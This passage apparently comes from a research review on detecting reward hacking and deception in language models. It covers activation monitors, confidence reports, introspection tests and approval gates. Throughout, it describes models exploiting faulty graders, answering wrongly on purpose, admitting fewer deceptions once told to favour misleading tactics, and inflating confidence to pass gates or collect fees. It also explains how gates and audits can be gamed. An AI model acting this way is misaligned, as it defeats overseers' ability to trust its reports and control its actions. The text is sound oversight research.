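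Recognition also persisted after hacking declined. The researchers copied the model at step 180 and trained the copy with the complete tests instead of the faulty ones. Hacking fell from 40 to 6 percent within 20 steps, but the combined score stayed near 0.73. When they brought back the faulty tests after 80 steps, hacking reached 25 percent again in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. A high combined score means that a model can exploit its grader, whether or not it currently does, so an alarm based on the score would keep sounding after an operator repaired the reward.

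### Reading the activations

A model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute as it processes text, may contain information that the model doesn't write down. Beigi and colleagues looked for directions in the activations that corresponded to the three abilities. Projections onto these directions predicted the scores of held-out replies with AUROCs of 0.86 for correctness self-assessment, 0.90 for proxy recognition and 0.85 for exploit reasoning. The projections crossed their thresholds at steps 22, 43 and 96, slightly before the replies did.

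The researchers found the directions using the model from step 200, after hacking had become common, and applied them to earlier versions. An operator at step 96 would need directions from a previous run, and those might not fit a different model. The directions seem to contribute to the hacking, because removing all three lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary coding fell only from 0.61 to 0.59. However, removing them increased ordinary failures when a grader was involved, so the researchers do not propose this as a fix.

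Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, built a monitor that works while a model is still writing. They used Falcon3-7B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and fine-tuned each with adapters, small sets of added parameters. One adapter learned from ordinary instructions and another from examples of reward hacking. The method then has four steps:

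1. Record activations from the last four layers while the model writes with each adapter.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder for each layer, a network that re-expresses the activations as a small number of active features.
3. Train a simple classifier on those features to tell the two adapters apart.
4. Average the classifier's probabilities over the response and the four layers, and flag the response if the average is at least 0.5.

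The researchers tested the monitor on new adapters whose training data contained 5, 10, 50 or 90 percent reward-hacking examples. The monitor's F1 scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.95 across the three models, measured against GPT-4o's judgements of which answers were hacks. The signal tended to be strongest early in the reasoning for Llama and near the end for Qwen, so how much warning a monitor gives within a response depends on the model.

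High F1 scores are possible without telling good answers from bad ones. If a share $h$ of the answers are hacks, a monitor that flags everything has

$$F_1 = \frac{2h}{1+h}$$

which is 0.89 when 80 percent are hacks. The classifier also learned to recognise which adapter was active, and every answer from the hacking adapter had the same label. It may partly detect the effects of that fine-tuning and not the act of exploiting a grader. The transfer results cover new mixtures of the same two kinds of data, so they do not show whether the monitor would catch a kind of hack missing from its training examples.

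In both studies, an outside observer reads the agent's activations. The agent does not receive the classifier's output, and the experiments do not show that it could report the same information itself. Both methods also need labelled examples, which makes them closer to the audits described earlier than to an agent noticing its own corrupted reward.

### Whether low confidence marks deceptive answers

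A simpler method is to ask the model. *Confidently Deceptive* describes experiments in which a model had to give two numbers with each answer: belief, or how likely the answer is to be correct, and commitment, or how firmly the model could defend the answer if challenged. A sincere speaker's belief and commitment usually rise and fall together, but a liar may firmly defend a claim they think is false.

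The experimenters used scenarios with conflicting incentives or outside pressure, and focused on prompts that did not ask for false answers. Another language model, GPT-5-Nano, classified each response as deceptive or not based on the reasoning and the answer. Its labels agreed well with those of human annotators, with an F1 score of 0.916 on deceptive responses.

| Model and test | AUROC of low belief |
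|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, DeceptionBench | 0.884 |
| Qwen3-32B, MASK | 0.864 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, DeceptionBench | 0.716 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, MASK | 0.825 |

Low commitment was a weaker signal, with AUROCs of 0.732 and 0.723 for Qwen. Commitment was also easier to inflate. When a prompt that asked for a false answer also requested maximum certainty, Qwen's average commitment on one set of ethical dilemmas rose from 0.438 to 0.850, while its belief stayed below 0.08. The wording of the question therefore matters, because an operator who asks "how confident are you?" may get a mixture of belief and commitment.

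The models' low belief in their deceptive answers did not depend entirely on the original prompt. When the experimenters showed the same models their answers in a new conversation, without the earlier instructions, belief averaged between 0.16 and 0.56 for the deceptive answers and between 0.77 and 0.81 for the others. But the models may have judged the answers afresh, as any other reader could.

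A further experiment tested whether a model that favours deceptive responses can still recognise them as deceptive. The experimenters fine-tuned Qwen on nearly 22,000 examples of unethical choices, then showed it one deceptive and one honest response and asked which it would be more likely to write. On DeceptionBench, it picked the deceptive response 73.5 percent of the time, up from 31.0 percent before fine-tuning. When asked directly, it still identified 95 to 99 percent of its deceptive responses as deceptive. Probes could also recover this judgement from the model's activations, but the experimenters found no evidence that the judgement was active while the model was writing.

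These experiments concern deception, not faulty rewards, but they suggest a useful question for a reward-hacking test. A model could be asked to estimate separately how likely its program is to pass and how likely the program is to do the task. The experiments don't show whether the second estimate would stay low after long training on a faulty verifier, because none of these models had earned rewards for the answers they doubted.

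### Evidence on introspection

A model can recognise a hack without introspection by reading its own program, comparing it with the task and concluding that the program cheats. A second model could do the same. Introspection would add something only if the model could report facts about its internal state that its text does not reveal, such as whether it meant to exploit the grader.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), at the AI company Anthropic, tested whether models notice changes to their own activations. To create an "all caps" pattern, for example, Lindsey subtracted a model's activations on a control text from its activations on a text in capital letters. Lindsey then added the pattern to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the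 injected concept about 20 percent of the time at the best layer and strength. In the "all caps" example, the model reported something unusual before the pattern had affected its text, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own words.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense, and the model later called it an accident. When he also added a "bread" pattern to the activations before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its account of its own intention therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state. Such an account can also be wrong, since the model had not chosen the word in either case.

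Lindsey stresses that models are highly unreliable at detecting patterns injected into their activations, and usually fail. The mechanism could be shallow and specialised, models may invent other details in their reports, and nothing like injection happens in ordinary use. The experiments did not involve reward hacking. A detector that caught 20 percent of cases under the best settings would still miss most of them, and a model may not recognise a trained exploit as unusual in the way it sometimes recognises an injected pattern.

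### Flaws that seem legitimate to the model

All this evidence concerns flaws that a model could in principle describe, such as leaked data, broken tests or false statements. But some faulty rewards favour traits that are not wrong in any single answer. MIRI recounts a case that OpenAI published in April 2026, in which a reward model gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on those scores learned to mention such creatures, and so did further models that developers fine-tuned on their outputs.

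A model that checked each of these answers against the user's request might find nothing wrong. Suppose creatures appear in 1 percent of good answers before training and 10 percent afterwards. Every answer could be acceptable, and only a count across many answers would reveal the change. The reward models that favoured long answers or high confidence ratings had the same kind of flaw. Understanding the purpose of a task doesn't help a model much in detecting a reward that slightly favours some acceptable answers over others.

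Training can also change what a model treats as true. *Confidently Deceptive* examined models that other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions falsely whenever an irrelevant trigger, such as a female name, appeared. One Qwen model trained with the female-name trigger had an average belief of 0.866 in its false answers. Its belief, commitment and token probabilities all separated false answers from correct ones no better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56. A faulty verifier that consistently rewarded a false answer might have a similar effect, in which case asking the model for its belief would not reveal the error.

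The programming study found the opposite, as training on a faulty reward made the model more likely to admit that hacked solutions failed. The studies differ in their models, tasks and training methods, so they can't show which outcome is more common. But they show that more training on wrong feedback can either increase or reduce recognition.

A model's idea of legitimate behaviour can change without any change to its weights. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents bid against each other for contracts in 50 invented business scenarios. Each agent was given its true costs and abilities, but the client saw only the agent's claims. After a session, the agent reflected on it and rewrote its instructions. Depending on the experiment, the researchers told the agent to reflect freely, to favour honesty or to favour misleading tactics. GPT-4o then compared the agents' claims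 with the facts and with the agents' own reports of whether they had been deceptive.

When the agents reflected freely or with a preference for honesty, they acknowledged every deception that GPT-4o found. When the researchers encouraged misleading tactics, Gemini 2.5 Pro acknowledged only 67 percent of its deceptions and Qwen3-Max-Preview 70 percent. Ying and colleagues attribute the drop to rationalisation, because the agents described their deceptive claims as strategic necessities.

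The perfect scores don't show that the agents could tell deceptive sessions from honest ones, because an agent that admitted deception every time would also acknowledge every case. Such an agent would seldom be wrong if nearly all sessions were deceptive, and in the main comparison GPT-4o found at least one falsehood in 90 to 98 percent of sessions after the agents had revised their instructions. The fall to about 70 percent is harder to dismiss, although the agents may have adopted a narrower meaning of "deception" from their new instructions rather than lost the ability to recognise it. Either way, an operator would get no admission in about three in ten deceptive cases. The operator could avoid the word by asking whether each claim matched the agent's private costs and abilities, but would have to know which facts to ask about.

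## What happens when confidence reports carry consequences

The agents in the previous section that questioned their own shortcuts or admitted to deception lost no reward for doing so. An agent can lose reward when an operator relies on such reports for safety. For example, if the operator blocks any action the agent is unsure about, an agent that reports doubt loses the reward for that action.

### An approval gate

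Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, study agents that must report their confidence before acting. A gate approves or blocks each action depending on the report $r$. A coding agent, for instance, might report 92 percent confidence in a change to a program before making it. If the action's true chance of success is $p$, the agent's expected payoff, leaving out a part that the report can't affect, is

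$$V(r) = -w_C\,(r-p)^2 + w_A\,q(r)\,R$$

The first term is the Brier penalty for a report that differs from $p$. In the second term, $q(r)$ is the probability of approval and $R$ is the task reward, which the agent receives only if the gate approves. The weights $w_C$ and $w_A$ set how much calibration and autonomy matter.

A helpful agent always picks the action with the highest task reward. A calibrated agent reports exactly $p$ for the action it picks, and a fully autonomous agent gets approval every time. Lovén and colleagues prove that no agent can be all three. They assume that the agent knows $p$ and the operator doesn't, and that on some tasks the most helpful action has a chance of success below the gate's threshold. The proof is short:

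1. Take a task where the most helpful action has a 60 percent chance of success and the gate requires 80 percent.
2. A helpful agent picks that action, and a calibrated agent reports 60 percent.
3. The gate blocks the action, so the agent is not fully autonomous.

The agent can achieve any two of the goals. It can report 60 percent and accept the block, or report 80 percent and act. It can also choose a safer but less useful action, if one has an 80 percent chance of success, and report that chance honestly.

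The theorem is close to a restatement of a gate's purpose, since a gate that never blocked anything would be useless. It also depends on confidence being calibrated for each individual action. Suppose half of an agent's actions have a 95 percent chance of success and the other half have a 65 percent chance. If the agent always reports 80 percent, its calibration error is zero, as it was for the earlier agent that stated 60 percent on every task, but the gate approves every action.

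### When overstating pays

The result about incentives is more informative. Suppose again that the action has a 60 percent chance of success and the gate requires 80 percent. Let $w_C = 1$ and the approval bonus $w_A R = 0.1$.

| Report | Brier term | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | −0.04 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 100% | −0.16 | 0.10 | −0.06 |

The agent does best by reporting exactly the threshold. In general, overstating pays if

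$$w_A R > w_C\,(r_{\min}-p)^2$$

where $r_{\min}$ is the threshold. With these numbers, the agent overstates its confidence in every action whose chance of success is between about 48 and 80 percent.

A gate has the same problem if its probability of approval rises gradually with reported confidence. If each extra point of reported confidence raises that probability by 2 percentage points, the agent gains most by overstating its confidence by about 10 points.

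The operator could anticipate this and raise the threshold. To approve only actions with at least a chance $p_{\min}$ of success, the threshold should be

$$r_0 = p_{\min} + \sqrt{w_A R / w_C}$$

If the bonus is 0.01 and $p_{\min}$ is 80 percent, the formula gives a threshold of 90 percent. The agent then reports 90 percent for actions with a chance of success between 80 and 90 percent, and reports honestly below 80. The gate approves the right actions even though some of the reports are false. But with a bonus of 0.1, the formula gives a threshold of 112 percent. Even a gate requiring a report of 100 percent would let through actions with a 68 percent chance of success.

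Agents may not learn these overstatements in training. When the gate has a sharp threshold, raising a report from 60 to 70 percent only increases the penalty, so an agent that explores little may stay honest. When the gate is gradual, even small increases in the report immediately raise the reward. For agents whose reports vary symmetrically around an average, Lovén and colleagues prove that the ordinary policy update always raises that average when it starts at the honest report.

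Their experiment selected among a model's answers instead of training the model. Qwen2.5-7B answered 100 questions on mathematics, facts and programming up to 32 times each, and the researchers took its confidence from token probabilities. For each question, they kept the answer with the highest payoff, using the known correct answer to calculate the Brier penalty. Without a bonus for passing the gate, choosing among 32 answers halved the average Brier score compared with taking a single answer. With a bonus weighted four times as heavily as the penalty, the score was 41 percent worse than with no bonus.

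The selected reports also clustered just above the threshold. On tasks where the model's accuracy was below the 70 percent threshold, 65.8 percent of selected reports were within ten points above the threshold, compared with 18.6 percent of reports without selection. These results confirm which reports the payoff favours, but they don't show that a model would learn to inflate its reports.

An operator can detect overstatement by comparing reports with outcomes, but this takes many outcomes. For 5 percent error rates, a sufficient number is

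$$\frac{2\ln 20}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the size of the overstatement. This is about 150 outcomes for an overstatement of 20 points and 600 for one of 10 points. The outcomes also have to come from trusted labels, since an agent calibrated to a faulty verifier would show no discrepancy.

### Reputation as a check

An agent that works for the same user repeatedly might stay honest to protect its reputation. *The Confidence Game* models this with a user who can do each task herself or pay a fee to an agent that may fail. She always succeeds on her own, but she would rather pay the fee than make the effort. If success is worth 10, her effort 6 and the fee 2, she should delegate only when the agent's chance of success is above 60 percent.

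The agent knows whether a task is easy or hard for it, and reports high or low confidence. Some agents always report honestly, while others report whatever brings in the most fees. The user doesn't know which kind of agent she has or how able it is. She can find out whether it succeeds at a task only by delegating the task to it.

In the two-round version of this game, honest reporting by fee-seeking agents is never an equilibrium, a pattern in which neither side could gain by changing its own behavior. If the user expected every agent to be honest, she would attribute any failure after a high report to bad luck. An agent could then claim high confidence in a hard task and collect the fee without damaging its reputation for honesty.

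How often the agent bluffs depends on its reputation. If the user would still trust it after a failure, it always reports high confidence. If a single failure would end the user's trust, it has to weigh the current fee against the next one. For example, if the agent succeeds on 15 percent of hard tasks, a bluff loses the next fee 85 percent of the time, so the agent always bluffs if the current fee is worth more to it than 85 percent of the next.

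A more patient agent bluffs only some of the time, but it never stops completely, because if it did, its failures would look innocent again. It bluffs more often when the user trusts it more, since a trusting user is more willing to blame failures on bad luck. The agent may also hide that a task is easy by reporting low confidence, but only if the user believes that fewer than half of agents are honest.

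A language model then played the agent and was given its true chance of success on each task. Across 100 combinations of user beliefs and patience, it reported high confidence on 56 percent of hard tasks and 98.3 percent of easy ones. Where the theory predicted that it would always bluff, it bluffed on 71.6 percent of hard tasks. One reason is that it predicted the user would accept a high-confidence report only 68 percent of the time, although she would always have accepted it.

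In a second test, the model answered multiple-choice mathematics questions and had to estimate its own chance of being right.

| Measure | Asked directly | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence minus accuracy | 9.6 points | 19.2 points |
| Mean confidence in right answers minus wrong answers | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
| Accuracy when confidence was at least 90% | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The second row matters most for an alarm. The model's reports for right and wrong answers moved closer together, so a user can't recover the original information by subtracting a fixed amount, as she could if the model had raised every report equally. The researchers calculate that reporting as in the first test would destroy 68 percent of what a user could gain by delegating if she took the reports at face value. About 71 percent of that loss would remain even if she knew exactly how the agent distorted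 its reports.

The incentive in these tests came from the description of the game, not from training, and the user was a mathematical rule instead of a person. The experiment therefore shows that a model can distort confidence it has been given when a situation rewards doing so, but not how often ordinary training produces this behaviour.

### Calibration rewards that favour wrong answers

Rewarding calibration can cause trouble even when the model's report has no effect on what it may do. The reward used by Damani and colleagues, described earlier, combines a correctness reward with a Brier penalty. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, examine what happens when the penalty has a different weight, $k$. A model that has a chance $p$ of being right, and honestly says so, has an expected reward of

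$$p - k\,p(1-p)$$

A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence close to zero earns about 0. At $k=1$, an honest attempt with probability $p$ of being right earns $p^2$ on average, which is always more. At $k=2$, it earns $p(2p-1)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below 50 percent. A model with a 30 percent chance of being right would then average −0.12 by trying and about 0 by answering wrongly on purpose.

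Tan and colleagues derive general conditions for avoiding this. Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a right answer given with confidence $c$, and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. Honest confidence is optimal, and a better chance of being right never lowers the expected reward, exactly when:

- $f'(c)/(c-1)$ equals $g'(c)/c$ at every confidence level;
- this common value is never positive, so extra confidence never reduces the reward for a right answer or raises it for a wrong one;
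- as confidence approaches zero, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

With a Brier penalty of weight $k$, the common value is $-2k$, so the first two conditions hold. When confidence is near zero, a right answer receives a reward of $1-k$ and a wrong one receives 0, so the third condition holds only if $k$ is at most 1.

The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with several rewards. The table shows its accuracy on the hard questions in two mathematics datasets, and on easy and hard questions about sets of paragraphs with some paragraphs removed.

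| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | Paragraphs, easy | Paragraphs, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 41.9% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier penalty, $k=1$ | 31.2% | 39.8% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and Brier penalty, $k=2$ | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At $k=2$, accuracy fell by more than half on the hard paragraph questions and by about a sixth on the easy ones, as it would if the model gave up mainly where it expected to fail. Some responses in the final training step were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On BigMath, the same reward did no visible damage, so an incentive to give up doesn't guarantee that the model will learn to do so.

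A model that answers every question wrongly with 0 percent confidence has a calibration error of zero. A calibration test would not detect this failure, so an operator also has to track accuracy.

Tan and colleagues also show that limiting the range of confidence can make some unsafe rewards safe. One logarithmic reward gives the model an incentive to make deliberate errors only when confidence is below 1 in 203. Preventing the model from reporting confidence below that level removes the incentive. Even without this limit, accuracy stayed close to its level under the correctness reward.

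These guarantees assume that the grader is right and that the report has no other consequences. Suppose the operator adds the earlier gate, with its bonus of 0.1, to the safe reward at $k=1$. A model with a 60 percent chance of being right expects a reward of 0.36 if it honestly reports 60 percent, which the gate blocks, and 0.42, including the bonus, if it reports 80 percent. A calibration reward that is safe by itself can become unsafe when a gate uses the same report.

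### Confidence as the reward

Some training methods use the model's own confidence as the reward, so they need no correct answers or outside verifier. One group rewards answers to which the model assigns high probability. Another samples several answers to a question and rewards those that agree with the majority. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) shows that both mainly strengthen preferences the model already has.

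For majority voting, let $m$ be the share of answers that agree with the majority. Each update balances the reward against a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the current policy. The policy that balances them best would raise the share to

$$m' = \frac{m\,e^{1/\beta}}{m\,e^{1/\beta}+1-m}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the majority answer's share would rise from 60 percent to 80 percent, then to 92 and 97 percent. Real updates move only part of the way to the values the formula gives, but He and colleagues prove that the share approaches 100 percent if the majority answer stays the same and every update raises its share. The formula does not depend on whether that answer is correct.

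A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with a majority-vote reward on about 17,000 mathematics problems at first did as well as a model trained with correct answers, or better. Later, its reward kept rising while its accuracy on separate test problems fell. The entropy of its outputs also fell faster than under training with correct answers, so an alarm triggered by rising uncertainty would probably have missed the problem.

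This study comes close to the missing experiment described earlier because it tracked a confidence signal, the observed reward and true performance together. But it is a special case because it rewarded the model for being consistent, so successful training should raise confidence. A deceptive reward from an outside grader might affect confidence differently.

The researchers tried five such methods with many settings, and nearly all eventually got worse. Even the most stable settings collapsed after roughly 1,000 steps. They also trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding low entropy. In 22 cases, training only made the model more confident in its original answer, right or wrong. In the other three, its preferred answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

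Training on small sets of 32 or 128 problems avoided the collapse and stayed stable for 600 steps, while sets of 512 or more consistently led to reward hacking. Training on the same 40 competition problems used for the test was also stable, and it raised accuracy. He and colleagues suggest that a small set changes the model's behaviour on particular problems without shifting its general policy.

"Stable" here describes the model's performance, not whether its confidence is reliable. In one run, the model trained on 32 problems, and its majority answers to nearly all of them were wrong. It still improved on a different set of problems, but the reward would have made it more confident in its initial wrong answers.

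An operator also can't detect the collapse from the reward, which keeps rising. He and colleagues propose measuring the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1 percent, and find that models that take longer to reach this point benefit more from ordinary reinforcement learning. They say this measure needs no correct labels, but they define reward accuracy by comparing the model's reward with the reward based on correct answers.

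One alternative is to have the model check its own work on tasks where checking is easier than solving. In an arithmetic puzzle, the model wrote expressions to reach a target number and then judged whether each one did, which is a simpler check than many tasks allow. The accuracy of these judgements fell around step 200 as the model began to exploit them, but it later recovered, and true performance kept improving.

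### Designs that keep reports honest

One remedy for the gate problem, used in a design by Lovén and colleagues, is to have a separate critic report the chance of success instead of the agent that benefits from approval. The critic receives only the Brier penalty, so it gains nothing from approval. The operator forgoes the tasks that the gate blocks. If 200 of 1,000 tasks fall below the threshold and half of those would have succeeded, the operator loses 100 successes.

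The agent could instead pass those tasks to a competent person, which would keep the successes but require that person to do 200 tasks. In the version that Lovén and colleagues analyse, the agent still reports its own confidence and still gains by overstating it, so the operator needs a way to enforce the agreement.

A critic also needs as much information as the agent has about the chance of success, and small errors affect the gate more than the calibration score. Suppose the true chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, and the critic's reports have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. The critic's average Brier score worsens by only 0.0025, but about 2 percent of all tasks pass the gate when they should not. A critic trained on a faulty verifier's decisions would also learn the verifier's errors.

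Random audits leave the report with the agent and make overstating riskier. Suppose the operator obtains trusted labels for a share $a$ of actions and applies a Brier penalty of weight $W$ only to those. The average weight is $aW$, so overstating pays whenever the required increase is less than

$$\sqrt{\frac{w_A R}{aW}}$$

With a bonus of 0.1, an audit rate of 10 percent and a penalty weight of 100, an agent can gain by overstating its confidence by up to 10 percentage points. Reducing that limit to 5 points takes four times as many audits or a penalty four times as large. Audits can therefore limit overstatement, but as long as the bonus remains, an agent whose confidence is just below the threshold can still gain by overstating it.

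Auditing only approved actions lets an agent avoid scrutiny by reporting low confidence. To prevent this, auditors would have to run some blocked actions, perhaps in an isolated copy of the system, to see what would have happened. Lovén and colleagues also cite a 2014 result by Chen and colleagues that a decision-maker can restore honest forecasts by choosing partly at random and adjusting the scores for the probability of each choice. This would require approving some actions with poor prospects. According to Lovén and colleagues, this method is also unavailable when the agent values approval itself, as it does here.

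The operator could instead record confidence without using it for rewards or approvals, which removes the agent's reason to distort it. But a drop in confidence then stops nothing automatically, so the agent may complete a harmful action before anyone looks at the record.

Developers also find it hard to observe a signal without ever acting on it. If they discard model versions that report low confidence, they favour overconfident versions even if confidence is never part of the training reward.

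A compromise is to use low confidence only to decide which cases a person checks, and to base any consequences on what the check finds. An agent that honestly reports doubt about a good action then loses only the time the check takes. But an agent that knows it is exploiting a faulty grader would lose its reward if the check exposed the exploit, so it would still gain by reporting high confidence to avoid the check.
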